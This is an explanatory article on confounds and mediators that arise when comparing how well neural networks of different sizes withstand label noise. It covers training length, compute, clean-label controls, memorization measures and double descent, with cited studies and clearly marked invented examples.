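# Confounds in comparing label-noise robustness across model sizes

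## Label noise, model size and the quantities that change with them

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". It is common because crowd workers or automatic tools usually label large datasets, and both make mistakes. A neural network that trains on such data can learn the errors along with the correct labels. The harm may depend on the network's size, meaning its number of adjustable values (parameters, or weights), and researchers have studied whether label noise harms larger networks more or less than smaller ones.

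Two papers disagree about whether widening a network helps against label noise. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, reported that it does. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, reported that with enough label noise, the widest networks do worse on new examples than networks of medium width. Both groups trained ResNets, a standard family of image-recognition networks, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so their results appear to contradict each other directly.

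The two studies trained their networks differently, though. Wen and colleagues made 200 passes over the training set, gave each network the whole set, and used one strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Xue and colleagues made 500 or 1,000 passes, gave each network a fifth of the training set in some experiments, and tried both the same strength of weight decay and one twice as large. More recently, Liu and Lu (2026) found in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* that larger networks generalize better from noisy labels, provided that the experimenter configures the optimizer and regularization suitably.

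### What happens when a network trains on wrong labels

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and produces a score for each of K classes. Training adjusts the weights until the highest score usually goes to the label supplied with each example. At every step, the training program computes a loss on a batch of examples (a number that grows as the scores move away from the labels) and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far the weights move.

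An epoch is one pass over the whole training set. Most experiments on images run for many epochs, so the network trains on every wrong label repeatedly. In single-pass training, it sees each example only once and cannot fit that example's label on a later pass.

The noise rate is the fraction of training examples whose label is wrong. Experimenters usually corrupt a clean dataset themselves, so that they know which labels are wrong. If they pick a fraction p of the examples and draw each new label from all K classes, some examples get their old label back. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the expected fraction of labels that change as p − p/K. A nominal noise rate of 20% is therefore 18% with ten classes and 10% with two. Liu and Lu draw the new label only from the incorrect classes, so every selected label changes.

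With enough parameters and enough epochs, a network reaches interpolation: close to zero error on the training set, wrong labels included. It gets there by memorization, that is, by fitting the wrong labels of particular examples even though the rest of the data point elsewhere. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a survey, give the formal definition that Feldman introduced. For an example x with label y, the memorization score is

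Pr[network outputs y for x, after training with (x, y)] − Pr[network outputs y for x, after training without (x, y)].

Computing the score exactly means retraining with each example left out, which takes far too much compute for a modern dataset. If the wrong label was chosen at random, the second probability can be treated as zero, because a network that never saw a given cat labelled "truck" has little reason to answer "truck". The score is then roughly the probability that a network trained on the example fits the wrong label. This shortcut is less reliable when the errors fall on similar classes, because a network may well mistake some cats for dogs even if those examples were left out of its training.

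*Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) describes how networks usually learn from noisy labels. In an early learning stage, they fit the correctly labelled examples and predict well on clean test data. In later epochs, they start to memorize the mislabelled examples, and their predictions get worse. Test accuracy thus peaks before training accuracy. Two networks stopped at the same epoch may be at different points in this process.

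Early learning is common but not universal. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic (given a and b, output the remainder of a + b after division by 113), computing each update on the entire training set. The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the correct ones. A three-layer network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, showed the same order. Liu and Lu suggest that in this kind of training, a wrongly labelled example can pull on the weights more strongly than a correctly labelled one. Most of the image experiments use small batches, so this finding does not contradict their results, but anyone who relies on early learning should check that it occurs in their own set-up.

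### The early demonstrations

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) made it widely known that networks can memorize at this scale. Zhang and colleagues replaced some or all of the labels in image datasets with random ones and trained standard networks without changing the learning rate schedule or any other setting. The networks fitted the corrupted CIFAR-10 training set perfectly at every noise level. Test error rose towards 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, as the noise approached 100%.

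The puzzle was that the same networks do well on test images when the labels are correct, so *Understanding deep learning* did not show that networks fail to generalize. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the lesson that the architecture alone explains too little, and that an account of generalization also has to consider factors such as the geometry of the data or the tendencies of the training algorithm. In a comparison of sizes, a network's parameter count therefore does not determine how many wrong labels it will end up fitting.

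Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared training on real data with training on noise, using small fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns, shared by many examples, before they memorize. They also found that some regularization techniques hinder memorization without impairing learning on real data. In earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes, networks trained with one or more regularizers still fitted random labels extremely well in most cases. The two results are compatible because a technique can slow memorization without preventing it, in which case its effect depends on how long training lasts.

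### Regularization, and the ways of enlarging a network

Regularization is anything in the training procedure that discourages the network from fitting the training set too closely. Weight decay is the commonest kind. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate η, a weight-decay strength λ and a gradient g (the direction and steepness in which the loss increases), one step changes a weight w as follows:

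new w = w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg.

Each training step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient, before applying the gradient from the data. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the starting values in Wen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the weight shrinks by one part in 20,000 per step. This is tiny, but it accumulates over many thousands of steps. Because the shrinkage depends on the product ηλ, an experimenter who lowers the learning rate for large networks also weakens their weight decay, perhaps unintentionally.

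"Larger" also has several meanings. An experimenter can add units to each layer (width) or add more layers (depth), and the two add parameters at different rates. Doubling the width quadruples the number of weights between two hidden layers, because it doubles both the inputs and the outputs. In Liu and Lu's networks, which have a single hidden layer, doubling the width only about doubles the number of weights. The same runs can therefore look quite different when plotted against width than when plotted against parameter count.

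Xue and colleagues also varied density, the fraction of weights that training may change, by holding randomly chosen weights at zero throughout. This gives finer control than width and works on intricate architectures that are hard to make narrower, but it changes more than the network's size. In a simplified linear model, they proved that cutting the density to a fraction α is exactly equivalent to dividing the weight decay λ by α, so a half-dense network behaves like a full one with twice the weight decay. In real networks, they found that density has effects beyond those of weight decay.

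### Confounds and mediators

Suppose a bakery wants to know whether its large oven makes better bread than its small one, but the senior baker always uses the large oven. The baker's skill is a confound because it varies with oven size and improves the bread regardless of the oven. Having the same baker use both ovens removes this confound.

The large oven also loses less heat when somebody opens the door, and the steadier heat gives a better loaf. Heat retention is a mediator, meaning that oven size affects the loaf through it. A tester who cooled the large oven to make the heat loss equal would remove part of the effect the bakery wanted to measure.

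The same distinction in symbols: let the error e depend on size s, a confound c and a mediator m, where m itself depends on s and c. When an experimenter goes from smaller to larger networks and lets c drift along, the error changes at the rate

de/ds = [∂e/∂s + (∂e/∂m)(∂m/∂s)] + [∂e/∂c + (∂e/∂m)(∂m/∂c)] · dc/ds.

The first bracket is the effect of size, including the part that passes through the mediator. The remaining terms come from the confound, and holding c fixed removes them because dc/ds is then zero. Holding m fixed as well removes the second term of the first bracket, leaving only the effect of size that does not pass through the mediator. This answers a narrower question, which is sometimes of interest.

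Faster fitting is the most important mediator for label noise. Liu and Lu observed that their larger networks memorized sooner, and *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, lists a similar finding for language models, that larger ones memorize a greater portion of the data before they overfit. If a wide network does badly because it fits the wrong labels by epoch 50, and a narrow one never fits them, width still caused the harm. It would therefore be a mistake to correct for fitting speed and conclude that width is harmless.

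The careful experiments in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) contain an unusually clear confound, although they varied the amount of noise and not model size. Peng and Jin added wrongly labelled examples to a fixed quantity of correct ones and lengthened training in proportion, so that the model always got the same amount of correct supervision. On the full ImageNet dataset of 1.28 million images, accuracy rose slightly, from 73.8% with no added noise to 74.8% with half the labels wrong. Peng and Jin attribute the gain to the extra training compute rather than the wrong labels, and they ran a separate analysis at a fixed budget to remove the effect of compute.

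An example that does concern size comes from a neighbouring field, reinforcement learning with noisy rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter language model at first scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter version at a noise rate of 0.40, by 0.804 to 0.769. After the experimenters added more 8-billion-parameter runs, the larger model's mean was about 0.817 and the order reversed. These were peak scores, and the two sets of runs gave different numbers of chances to pick a good checkpoint (a saved state of the model). The paper draws no conclusion about which size is more robust, which seems right.

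The same quantity can be a confound in one experiment and a mediator in another. If a laboratory trains its large networks for fewer epochs to save compute, the number of epochs is a confound. If every network stops when its accuracy on held-out data peaks, and the large ones peak sooner, the number of epochs is a mediator because it is a consequence of size, and equalizing it would distort the result. Readers need to know how the experimenter chose the value to tell which case applies.

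### Examples, epochs and compute

Some of the quantities that change with size are tied together by arithmetic. Two relations do most of the work:

examples processed = unique examples × epochs

compute ≈ k × parameters × examples processed

Unique examples are the distinct examples in the training set, and compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The second relation roughly holds because each weight is used in a fixed number of multiplications and additions for every example, first to produce the scores and then to calculate the correction. The constant k depends on the architecture. It is larger for convolutional networks, which apply each weight at many positions in the image, but changes little when an experimenter widens all layers of one design together.

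Wen and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, processing 10 million examples in total. In the runs where each network got a fifth of the data, Xue and colleagues made 1,000 passes over 10,000 images, which also comes to 10 million examples, but each wrong label appeared five times as often. Liu and Lu trained for 200,000 epochs on about 6,400 examples, processing about 1.3 billion in total. A paper that reports only the number of examples processed, or only the number of epochs, omits information relevant to memorization.

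Wen and colleagues widened their network by a factor of up to four, which multiplies its parameters by about sixteen. They kept the data and the number of epochs fixed, so compute also rose about sixteenfold. To keep compute equal, they would have had to train the widest network on a sixteenth as many examples as the narrowest, which was trained for 200 epochs. They could have done this by training for only 12 or 13 epochs, or by training for 200 epochs on about 3,100 unique images. Either change could alter how many wrong labels the network fits. No experiment can hold unique examples, epochs and compute all constant while the number of parameters changes.

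Whether the extra compute is a confound depends on the experimenter's question. If the dataset and training recipe are fixed and the question is whether to use a bigger network, the experimenter can treat the extra compute as part of using a bigger network and not control for it. If the total compute is fixed, the extra compute is a confound, because a smaller network could have used the same number of operations to train on more data or for more epochs.

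## Defining and measuring robustness across sizes

Researchers use "robustness to label noise" for at least five quantities, and a larger network can be more robust than a smaller one on some of them and less robust on others. An experimenter therefore has to choose which quantity to compare before deciding what to hold constant.

| Measure | Question it answers | What the experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|
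| Clean test error after noisy training | Which size gives the best classifier from this noisy dataset? | Test examples with correct labels |
| Loss of accuracy relative to a clean-trained network of the same size | How much harm does the noise do at each size? | An extra training run per size, on correct labels |
| Fraction of wrong labels fitted | How much of the noise did the network memorize? | A record of which training labels are wrong |
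| Best accuracy before memorization | How good would the network be if training stopped at the ideal moment? | Clean test accuracy throughout training |
| Accuracy of a linear probe | How much useful information do the network's internal features hold? | A small set of correctly labelled examples |

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal features as input. To train one, the experimenter freezes the network trained on noisy labels, removes its output layer and trains a new one on a few correctly labeled examples.

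Clean test error is enough for choosing the best classifier trained on a noisy dataset. But the claim that larger networks are more or less robust to label noise is about how much accuracy they lose because of it.

### The clean-label control

Here is an invented example with two models, each trained once on correct labels and once on noisy ones.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after clean training | 88% | 94% |
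| Accuracy after noisy training | 78% | 82% |
| Points lost | 10 | 12 |
| Error, clean to noisy | 12% to 22% (× 1.8) | 6% to 18% (× 3) |

The large model is four points better than the small one under noise. However, it also loses more points, and its error triples while the small model's error grows by a factor of 1.8. A paper could truthfully report any of these as its robustness result.

The size-by-noise interaction is the difference between the two losses:

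(94 − 82) − (88 − 78) = 2 percentage points.

Without the clean-trained models, a reader would see only 82% against 78% and might conclude that the large model resists noise better. In fact it was already six points ahead on correct labels, and the noise cut its lead to four. Every size therefore needs its own clean-label control, meaning a run with the same architecture and training procedure but correct labels. (A later section covers the regression that estimates the interaction from many runs.)

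The comparison can also depend on whether robustness is measured by the drop in accuracy or by the ratio of noisy to clean error. If the large model had fallen only to 85%, it would have lost 9 points, fewer than the small model, but its error would still have grown by a factor of 2.5, compared with 1.8 for the small model. The drop in points is the number of additional mistakes per hundred test examples, while the ratio measures the increase relative to the model's clean error. Larger models usually start from a lower clean error, so ratios tend to make them look more fragile. Both scales are defensible, so the experimenter should choose one before seeing the results.

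Corrupting labels adds wrong labels and also removes correct ones. With 50,000 examples and a noise rate of 20%, the noisy run has 40,000 correct labels and the clean control has 50,000. A second control, trained on only the 40,000 correctly labeled examples, would show how much of the drop in performance comes from having less correct data. This second control is worth running if one model size needs more data than the other.

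Even the clean control has some label noise. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) saw a bump in test error at intermediate widths on CIFAR-10 without adding any noise, and they suspect that mistakes in the dataset's original labels caused it.

The best accuracy before memorization divides the loss into two parts. Suppose that during noisy training the small model's test accuracy peaked at 80% before falling to 78%, and the large model's peaked at 88% before falling to 82%. Of the small model's 10-point loss, 8 points came before the peak and 2 after it. Of the large model's 12-point loss, 6 came before and 6 after. With early stopping (discussed in a later section), the large model would lose fewer points than the small one, reversing the comparison. However, the peak slightly overstates accuracy, because the highest point of a jagged curve is partly luck.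 Choosing the stopping point on one held-out set and measuring accuracy on another avoids this.

### When the test labels are wrong too

Many real datasets have no clean test set, because the same process labelled the training and test examples. With symmetric noise, the effect of wrong test labels on measured error is easy to derive. Let e be a model's clean test error, K the number of classes and p the fraction of test labels that are wrong.

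A fraction 1 − p of the test labels are correct, and on these the model appears wrong with probability e. On the remaining fraction p, the model appears right only if it makes a mistake and the mistake happens to match the wrong label. This has probability e/(K − 1), because the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. Adding the two parts gives

noisy error = (1 − p)e + p(1 − e/(K − 1)) = p + e(1 − pK/(K − 1)).

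With ten classes and p = 0.15, e is multiplied by 1 − 0.15 × 10/9 = 0.833, so the gap between any two models shrinks by about 17%. In the invented example, clean errors of 22% and 18% after noisy training become measured errors of 33.3% and 30%, and the gap falls from 4 points to 3.3. The size-by-noise interaction shrinks by the same factor.

Ratios suffer more because of the added constant p. The large model's error rises from 6% to 18% on clean test labels but from 20% to 30% on noisy ones, so a factor of 3 becomes 1.5. For the small model, 1.8 becomes 1.3. Anyone who reports ratios should convert back to clean error first:

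clean error = (noisy error − p) / (1 − pK/(K − 1)).

The conversion magnifies sampling error because it divides by a number below one. For a ten-class model with 20% clean error, 15% test noise roughly doubles the number of test examples needed for a given precision, and 50% noise multiplies it by nearly eight. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) ran into this problem in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*. Their small noisy validation sets predicted clean test accuracy poorly, and would have needed to be about ten times as large to match the measure they propose instead.

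The derivation assumes that the noise in the test labels is independent of the model's errors. This holds if a random number generator corrupted the labels. It often fails with human annotators, who confuse the same similar classes as networks do. It can also fail if one group of annotators labelled both the training and test sets, because a network can learn their habitual mistakes and be scored as correct for repeating them.

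The resulting bias can be larger than the effect of size. In the example, the formula assumes that the large model's answers match 2% of the wrong test labels (18% divided by nine). If the model had learned the annotators' habits and matched half of them, its measured error would be about 7 points lower, nearly twice the true gap between the two models, with no change on the correctly labelled test examples. If larger networks learn such habits more readily, a noisy test set will make them look more robust than they are.

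### Accuracy and test loss can disagree

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. The usual test loss, cross-entropy, also depends on confidence. For each example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

Suppose the small model, at 78% accuracy, gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.63. The large model, at 82%, is much surer of itself and gives the correct class 0.99 when right and 0.001 when wrong. Its average loss is 1.25, about twice as high, although it makes fewer mistakes. (These numbers are invented as well.)

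Memorization can produce this kind of overconfidence. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels but different starting weights, and all of them fit the training set almost perfectly. As training went on, the networks became more confident on unseen images but disagreed more with one another, and their accuracy stayed close to chance. Networks trained on the true labels largely agreed with one another on unseen images. Because all the labels in the memorization experiment were random, the effect is probably weaker at ordinary noise rates. But it suggests that if a larger network memorizes more, its test loss may get worse even where its accuracy does not.

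Dividing all of a network's scores by a positive constant changes its confidence but not its accuracy, because the highest score stays the highest. If dividing by a constant chosen on held-out data removes the larger network's disadvantage in test loss, the disadvantage came from overconfidence, not additional mistakes.

### Counting the wrong labels that a network fits

An experimenter who has corrupted the labels can measure memorization directly, as the training accuracy on the examples with wrong labels. The main difficulty is that two networks that both interpolate have each fitted 100% of the wrong labels, so the measure cannot distinguish them.

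The ceiling depends on the amount of data. Attri and Guth also trained networks at eight widths on five fractions of CIFAR-10, from a sixteenth to the whole training set, for up to 100 epochs. With random labels, the width needed for memorization grew roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of examples, so ten times the data required about 2.5 times the width. A comparison of two widths could therefore find no difference on a small dataset but a large difference on a bigger one.

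Training time also matters. At one fixed width, Attri and Guth found that, perhaps surprisingly, networks needed fewer epochs to fit a larger set of random labels than a smaller one. Their fitted curve gives about 36 epochs to reach 95% training accuracy on all 50,000 images, but nearly 60 on a sixteenth of them. They do not know why. A larger set means more weight updates per epoch in this experiment, but the effect mostly persisted for random labels when they scaled the batch size to keep updates per epoch roughly constant.

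In real datasets, nobody knows which labels are wrong. Forouzesh and colleagues proposed susceptibility as a substitute. The experimenter sets aside a batch of images and gives them random labels. At regular points in training, a copy of the network takes a single training step on this batch, and the experimenter records how far the loss on the batch falls before discarding the copy. Susceptibility is the average of these falls so far:

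susceptibility = average of (loss on the random batch before the step − loss after it).

High susceptibility means that the network adapts readily to arbitrary labels. On CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.884 with the fraction of wrong labels fitted, across convolutional networks ranging from a plain five-layer design to much more elaborate ones.

A network that gives the same answer to every input has low susceptibility to memorization but is not a good model, so Forouzesh and colleagues combined susceptibility with training accuracy. Networks with low susceptibility and above-average training accuracy averaged 76% test accuracy. The average was 70.6% for networks with high susceptibility and similarly high training accuracy, and 52.5% for those with low susceptibility but poor training accuracy.

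This seems to be good evidence that susceptibility tracks memorization, but weaker evidence about size, because the networks also differed in architecture and training settings. The measure itself is also confounded, because the fall in loss depends on the learning rate of the single step. If an experimenter tunes the learning rate for each size, susceptibility may differ between sizes for that reason alone. Using one fixed learning rate for the measuring step would avoid this.

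Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, left the real labels unchanged and gave every training image an additional random label. They attached a second output layer, which learned to predict the random labels from the network's last hidden features. The rest of the network received no training signal from these labels. If the second layer can predict them, the features must identify individual images.

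On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of this second layer rose with the network's width until it reached 100%. It also tracked how well the network fit real noisy labels. In a transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% noise, stronger weight decay pushed both measures close to zero. However, a wider network passes more features to the second layer, which therefore has more weights of its own. Becker and colleagues checked that the layer could not predict random labels from an untrained network, but they report this check for only one transformer, not across the range of widths.

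Their experiments also show why the amount of memorization is a poor measure of harm. With the original labels on both datasets, a penalty that suppressed memorization raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points but lowered it on CIFAR-100. They favour the explanation that a small dataset contains many unusual but correctly labelled examples, which a network has to memorize to recognize similar ones later. Forouzesh and colleagues likewise found networks that had fitted every wrong label and still had high test accuracy.

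### Memorization of individual examples

Feldman's memorization score compares training with and without a given example. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) estimated this score for image classifiers of different sizes. For each architecture, they trained networks on 400 random subsets, each containing 70% of the data, and compared the networks that had trained on a given example with those that had not.

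On CIFAR-100, the average score rose from the 8-layer ResNet to the 20-layer one, then fell slightly up to 110 layers. Accuracy on examples in the training subset had reached about 100%, while accuracy on left-out examples kept improving, so the difference between them shrank. On ImageNet, the networks never reached 100%, and the average score increased with size throughout.

Scores rise with depth for some examples and fall for others, which the average does not show. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 examples by how their scores changed with depth, using two thresholds for what counts as a change.

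| Change in score with depth | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Increasing | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Decreasing | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rising, then falling | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

These counts do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that larger models memorize most examples less. Even together, the examples whose memorization decreases with model size and those whose memorization rises and then falls account for only 46% or 29%, depending on the threshold.

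The increasing group is the most relevant to label noise. Lukasik and colleagues inspected these images by eye and judged many to be ambiguous or mislabelled. They were judging the dataset's existing labels, as their main experiments added no noise, but the definition of the score predicts the same pattern. When an image is difficult but correctly labelled, a larger network is more likely to get the label right without having trained on it, which lowers the score. If the image is randomly mislabelled, better generalization makes the network even less likely to give the wrong label without having trained on it, so the score stays high or rises.

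The average memorization score over a training set can fall with model size while memorization of the wrong labels grows. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the average score for those examples rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while the average for the correctly labelled examples falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The overall average drops from 0.32 to 0.27. A study of label noise should therefore report the average for each group separately.

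*Captured by Captions* (2025) found a comparable pattern in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. On the paper's own memorization measure, images with deliberately wrong captions averaged 0.586 and correctly captioned ones averaged 0.440. The difference between model sizes was much smaller, at 0.457 for the larger model and 0.438 for the smaller. The figures for model size are overall averages, so they do not show whether the larger model's additional memorization came from images with wrong captions or correct ones.

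Substitutes for the memorization score that take less compute can miss all of this. Lukasik and colleagues tested two that correlate well with the score, but neither reproduced the split between examples with very high and very low scores, which became sharper with model size. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between their random-label measure and the memorization score across individual examples. Repeated estimates of their measure had a correlation of about 0.9, so sampling error does not explain the low figure. The two measure different things. An image with a near-duplicate in the training set gets a low memorization score because the network can infer its label from the duplicate, but the network may still encode the image individually. Two papers that both claim to measure memorization across sizes may therefore disagree even if neither made an error.

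### Where the wrong labels go inside a network

A wide network can fit all the wrong labels and still classify new images well. Gu and colleagues suspected that wide networks isolate mislabelled examples, placing each one among correctly labelled examples of its true class. A mislabelled cat image would then affect predictions for very few new cat images. To test this, they found each mislabelled training image's nearest correctly labelled neighbours in the last hidden layer and checked whether most of those neighbours belonged to the image's true class.

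One study used the same training recipe for all widths of an architecture and set the label noise to 10% or 20%. In a simple fully connected network trained on 4,000 MNIST digits, the proportion of mislabelled images with neighbours from their true class was around 70% at widths just below interpolation and nearly 100% in the widest networks. In a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the proportion dipped near interpolation and recovered to about 60%. In ResNets on the same data, it fell to zero once the networks were wide enough to interpolate and stayed there, with the mislabelled images lying among examples of the class they had been wrongly assigned.

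Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the ResNet result contradicts their hypothesis. The ResNets' test error still fell again at large widths, so isolation in the last hidden layer cannot be necessary for that improvement, though isolation may partly explain it in simpler networks. The widest plain networks beat the ResNets by about five points of test accuracy under noise, which fits the idea that isolation helps, but the two architectures differ in many other ways.

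In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared networks trained on noisy labels with networks of the same width trained on clean ones. For each test image, they found its nearest neighbour in one network's feature space and ranked how near that neighbour was in the other's. They scaled the average rank so that 0 means the nearest neighbours are the same in both networks and 1 means they are unrelated.

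For the last hidden layer, this number approached zero as width increased, whether or not the labels contained moderate noise. The final scores, one layer later, still differed, and the difference grew with the noise. So in very wide networks, most of the damage appears to be in the output layer. In narrow networks, by contrast, a little noise made the hidden features slightly more informative than those from clean training. Umar and colleagues used the same plain convolutional design as Gu and colleagues, and a single-hidden-layer network on MNIST. They did not test ResNets, where the nearest-neighbour results were reversed.

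If the damage is in the output layer, replacing that layer with a linear probe should repair much of it. *How does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* defines robustness as the test performance of such a probe, a linear model trained on the network's features with a small set of clean labels. A network could therefore be highly robust even though its own predictions are poor. In some cases, the probes matched or beat sophisticated methods for training on noisy labels. The measure suits someone who can check a few hundred labels, but it is not very informative about a network used with its original output layer.

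Network size also confounds linear probes. A wider network supplies more features, and with enough features, even random ones support a good classifier. Umar and colleagues found that as their MNIST networks and training sets grew together, features learned from clean labels became increasingly interchangeable with features from an untrained, random network. A wide network may therefore score well on a probe because of its width rather than because it learned good features despite the noise. Probing an untrained network of the same width shows how much of the score comes from width alone.

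## Effective model complexity: how size and training combine

A small network that trains for a long time can fit more wrong labels than a large one that trains briefly. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed a measure that covers both the network and its training. This measure, effective model complexity (EMC), is the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches close to zero training error on average.

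In symbols, let T be a training procedure, S a training set of n examples, and T(S) the network that T produces from S. Then

EMC(T) = max { n : average over S of [error of T(S) on S] ≤ ε }.

The average is over random training sets of size n, and ε is a small tolerance. Nakkiran and colleagues use ε = 0.1, or 10% training error, and acknowledge they have no principled way to choose it.

The procedure T includes the architecture, its width, the optimizer, the learning rate, any regularization and the number of epochs. Training the same network for 400 epochs instead of 40 therefore raises its EMC without adding parameters. Wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones, so a higher noise rate lowers EMC. Older measures of capacity, such as Rademacher complexity (roughly, how well an architecture can fit random labels), do not depend on training time or the actual labels.

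A study of label noise should set the tolerance ε well below the noise rate p. If a network has fitted every correct label and a fraction m of the wrong ones, its training error is p(1 − m). At 20% noise, it meets the 10% tolerance once it has fitted half the wrong labels. At 10% noise or less, it meets the tolerance without fitting any of them. With ε = 0.02 and 20% noise, it has to fit 90% of the wrong labels.

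### Three regimes

Nakkiran and colleagues compare EMC with the number of training examples n, and put forward a hypothesis with three cases:

- If EMC is sufficiently smaller than n (the under-parameterized regime), any change to the procedure that raises EMC lowers test error.
- If EMC is sufficiently larger than n (the over-parameterized regime), any such change also lowers test error.
- If EMC is close to n (the critical regime), such a change may raise or lower test error.

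A procedure that passes through all three regimes can produce double descent, in which test error falls, rises near the interpolation threshold (where EMC equals n), and then falls again.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an intuition for the peak. A network at the threshold can only just fit its training set, so it has effectively one way to do so, and forcing it to fit wrong labels as well ruins its predictions on other inputs. A much larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels without doing much harm to other predictions. They note that theorists have justified this explanation for linear models, but it remains a conjecture for deep networks.

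They also trained five ResNets at each width, each with its own random draw of 15% wrong labels, and combined their predictions by voting. Voting helped most near the threshold, which suggests that networks there depend heavily on which labels happen to be wrong. Some of the gain may come from the fact that five independent draws contain more information about each image's true label than one does. But this was true at every width, so it does not obviously explain why the gain was largest near the threshold.

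The hypothesis is informal. Nakkiran and colleagues do not define "sufficiently" smaller or larger, and they do not know what determines the width of the critical regime. An experimenter can therefore tell that a network is near the threshold, but not exactly how far from it a network must be to fall outside the critical regime.

### Width, epochs and examples in the experiments

For their main image experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% or 20% label noise. They used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, at a constant learning rate of 0.0001 for 4,000 epochs, with no weight decay. They augmented the training data with random crops and mirror images.

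At the end of training, test error peaked around the width at which networks first reached near-zero training error, and fell again at larger widths. Without added noise, the CIFAR-10 curve had a plateau instead of a peak. The CIFAR-100 curve peaked even without added noise, although Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, point out that CIFAR-100 already has many more wrong or ambiguous labels.

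Nakkiran and colleagues then mapped test error against width and epochs together. The error depends on both, and the three regimes look quite different over time:

| Network | Test error as training continues |
|---|---|
| Small, never fits the training set | Keeps falling |
| Medium, only just fits it by the end | Falls, then rises |
| Large, fits it well before the end | Falls, rises, then falls again |

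Stopping early helps the medium network most clearly. Whether it helps the large network depends on whether the second fall in test error goes lower than the first.

Adding label noise, using augmentation and adding training examples each moved the peak towards larger networks. Noise and augmentation make the training set harder to fit, which lowers EMC at a given width. Adding examples raises n without changing the training procedure, so a network needs a higher EMC to reach the threshold.

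As a result, more data does not always help. Over a range of widths, five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels did no better with four times as many examples. Some sizes of transformer (the architecture behind most language models) were worse at translating German into English when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000. Nakkiran and colleagues added no label noise in the translation experiments.

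The convolutional experiments also show why a study has to specify its training procedure fully. Each network got 500,000 weight updates on batches of 128 images, which is 1,280 epochs on CIFAR-10's full training set but 5,120 on a quarter of it. Fixing the number of epochs instead would be a different procedure, and the threshold could fall at a different width.

The location of the peak does not carry over between studies for the same reason. The 4,000-epoch runs processed 200 million images each, twenty times as many as the 200-epoch runs by Wen and colleagues. A model wide enough to be well past the threshold after 4,000 epochs may not have reached it after 200.

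### How two sizes can swap places

Here is an invented example with a narrow and a wide network, both trained on 50,000 images with 20% label noise. Test error is measured on clean labels.

| Epochs | EMC, narrow | EMC, wide | Test error, narrow | Test error, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6,000 | 20,000 | 25% | 18% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 20% | 27% |
| 4,000 | 50,000 | 400,000 | 26% | 21% |

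After 30 epochs, both networks are under-parameterized. The wide one has a higher effective model complexity because it learns faster, and its test error is lower.

After 200 epochs, the wide network's EMC has reached 50,000, the size of the training set. It has only just fit the wrong labels, and its test error is at its peak. The narrow network is still under-parameterized and has kept improving, so it is now 7 points ahead.

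After 4,000 epochs, the narrow network has also reached the threshold. The wide network is far past it and has partly recovered, so it leads again, by 5 points.

Changing only the number of examples can have the same effect. With both networks still trained for 200 epochs, the narrow network's EMC is 20,000 and the wide network's is 50,000. Cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 20,000 puts the narrow network at its threshold, while the wide network's EMC is now 2.5 times n. The narrow network's error might rise from 20% to 35% and the wide network's only from 27% to 29%, which would reverse their order.

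In every comparison in the example, both networks make the same number of passes over the same data, so matching epochs does not prevent the reversal. Clean-label controls do not remove it either. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on correct labels show a plateau near the threshold instead of a peak, so most of the peak remains in the size-by-noise interaction. An experimenter who tested only one training length could honestly report either that width helps against label noise or that it hurts, depending on the length chosen.

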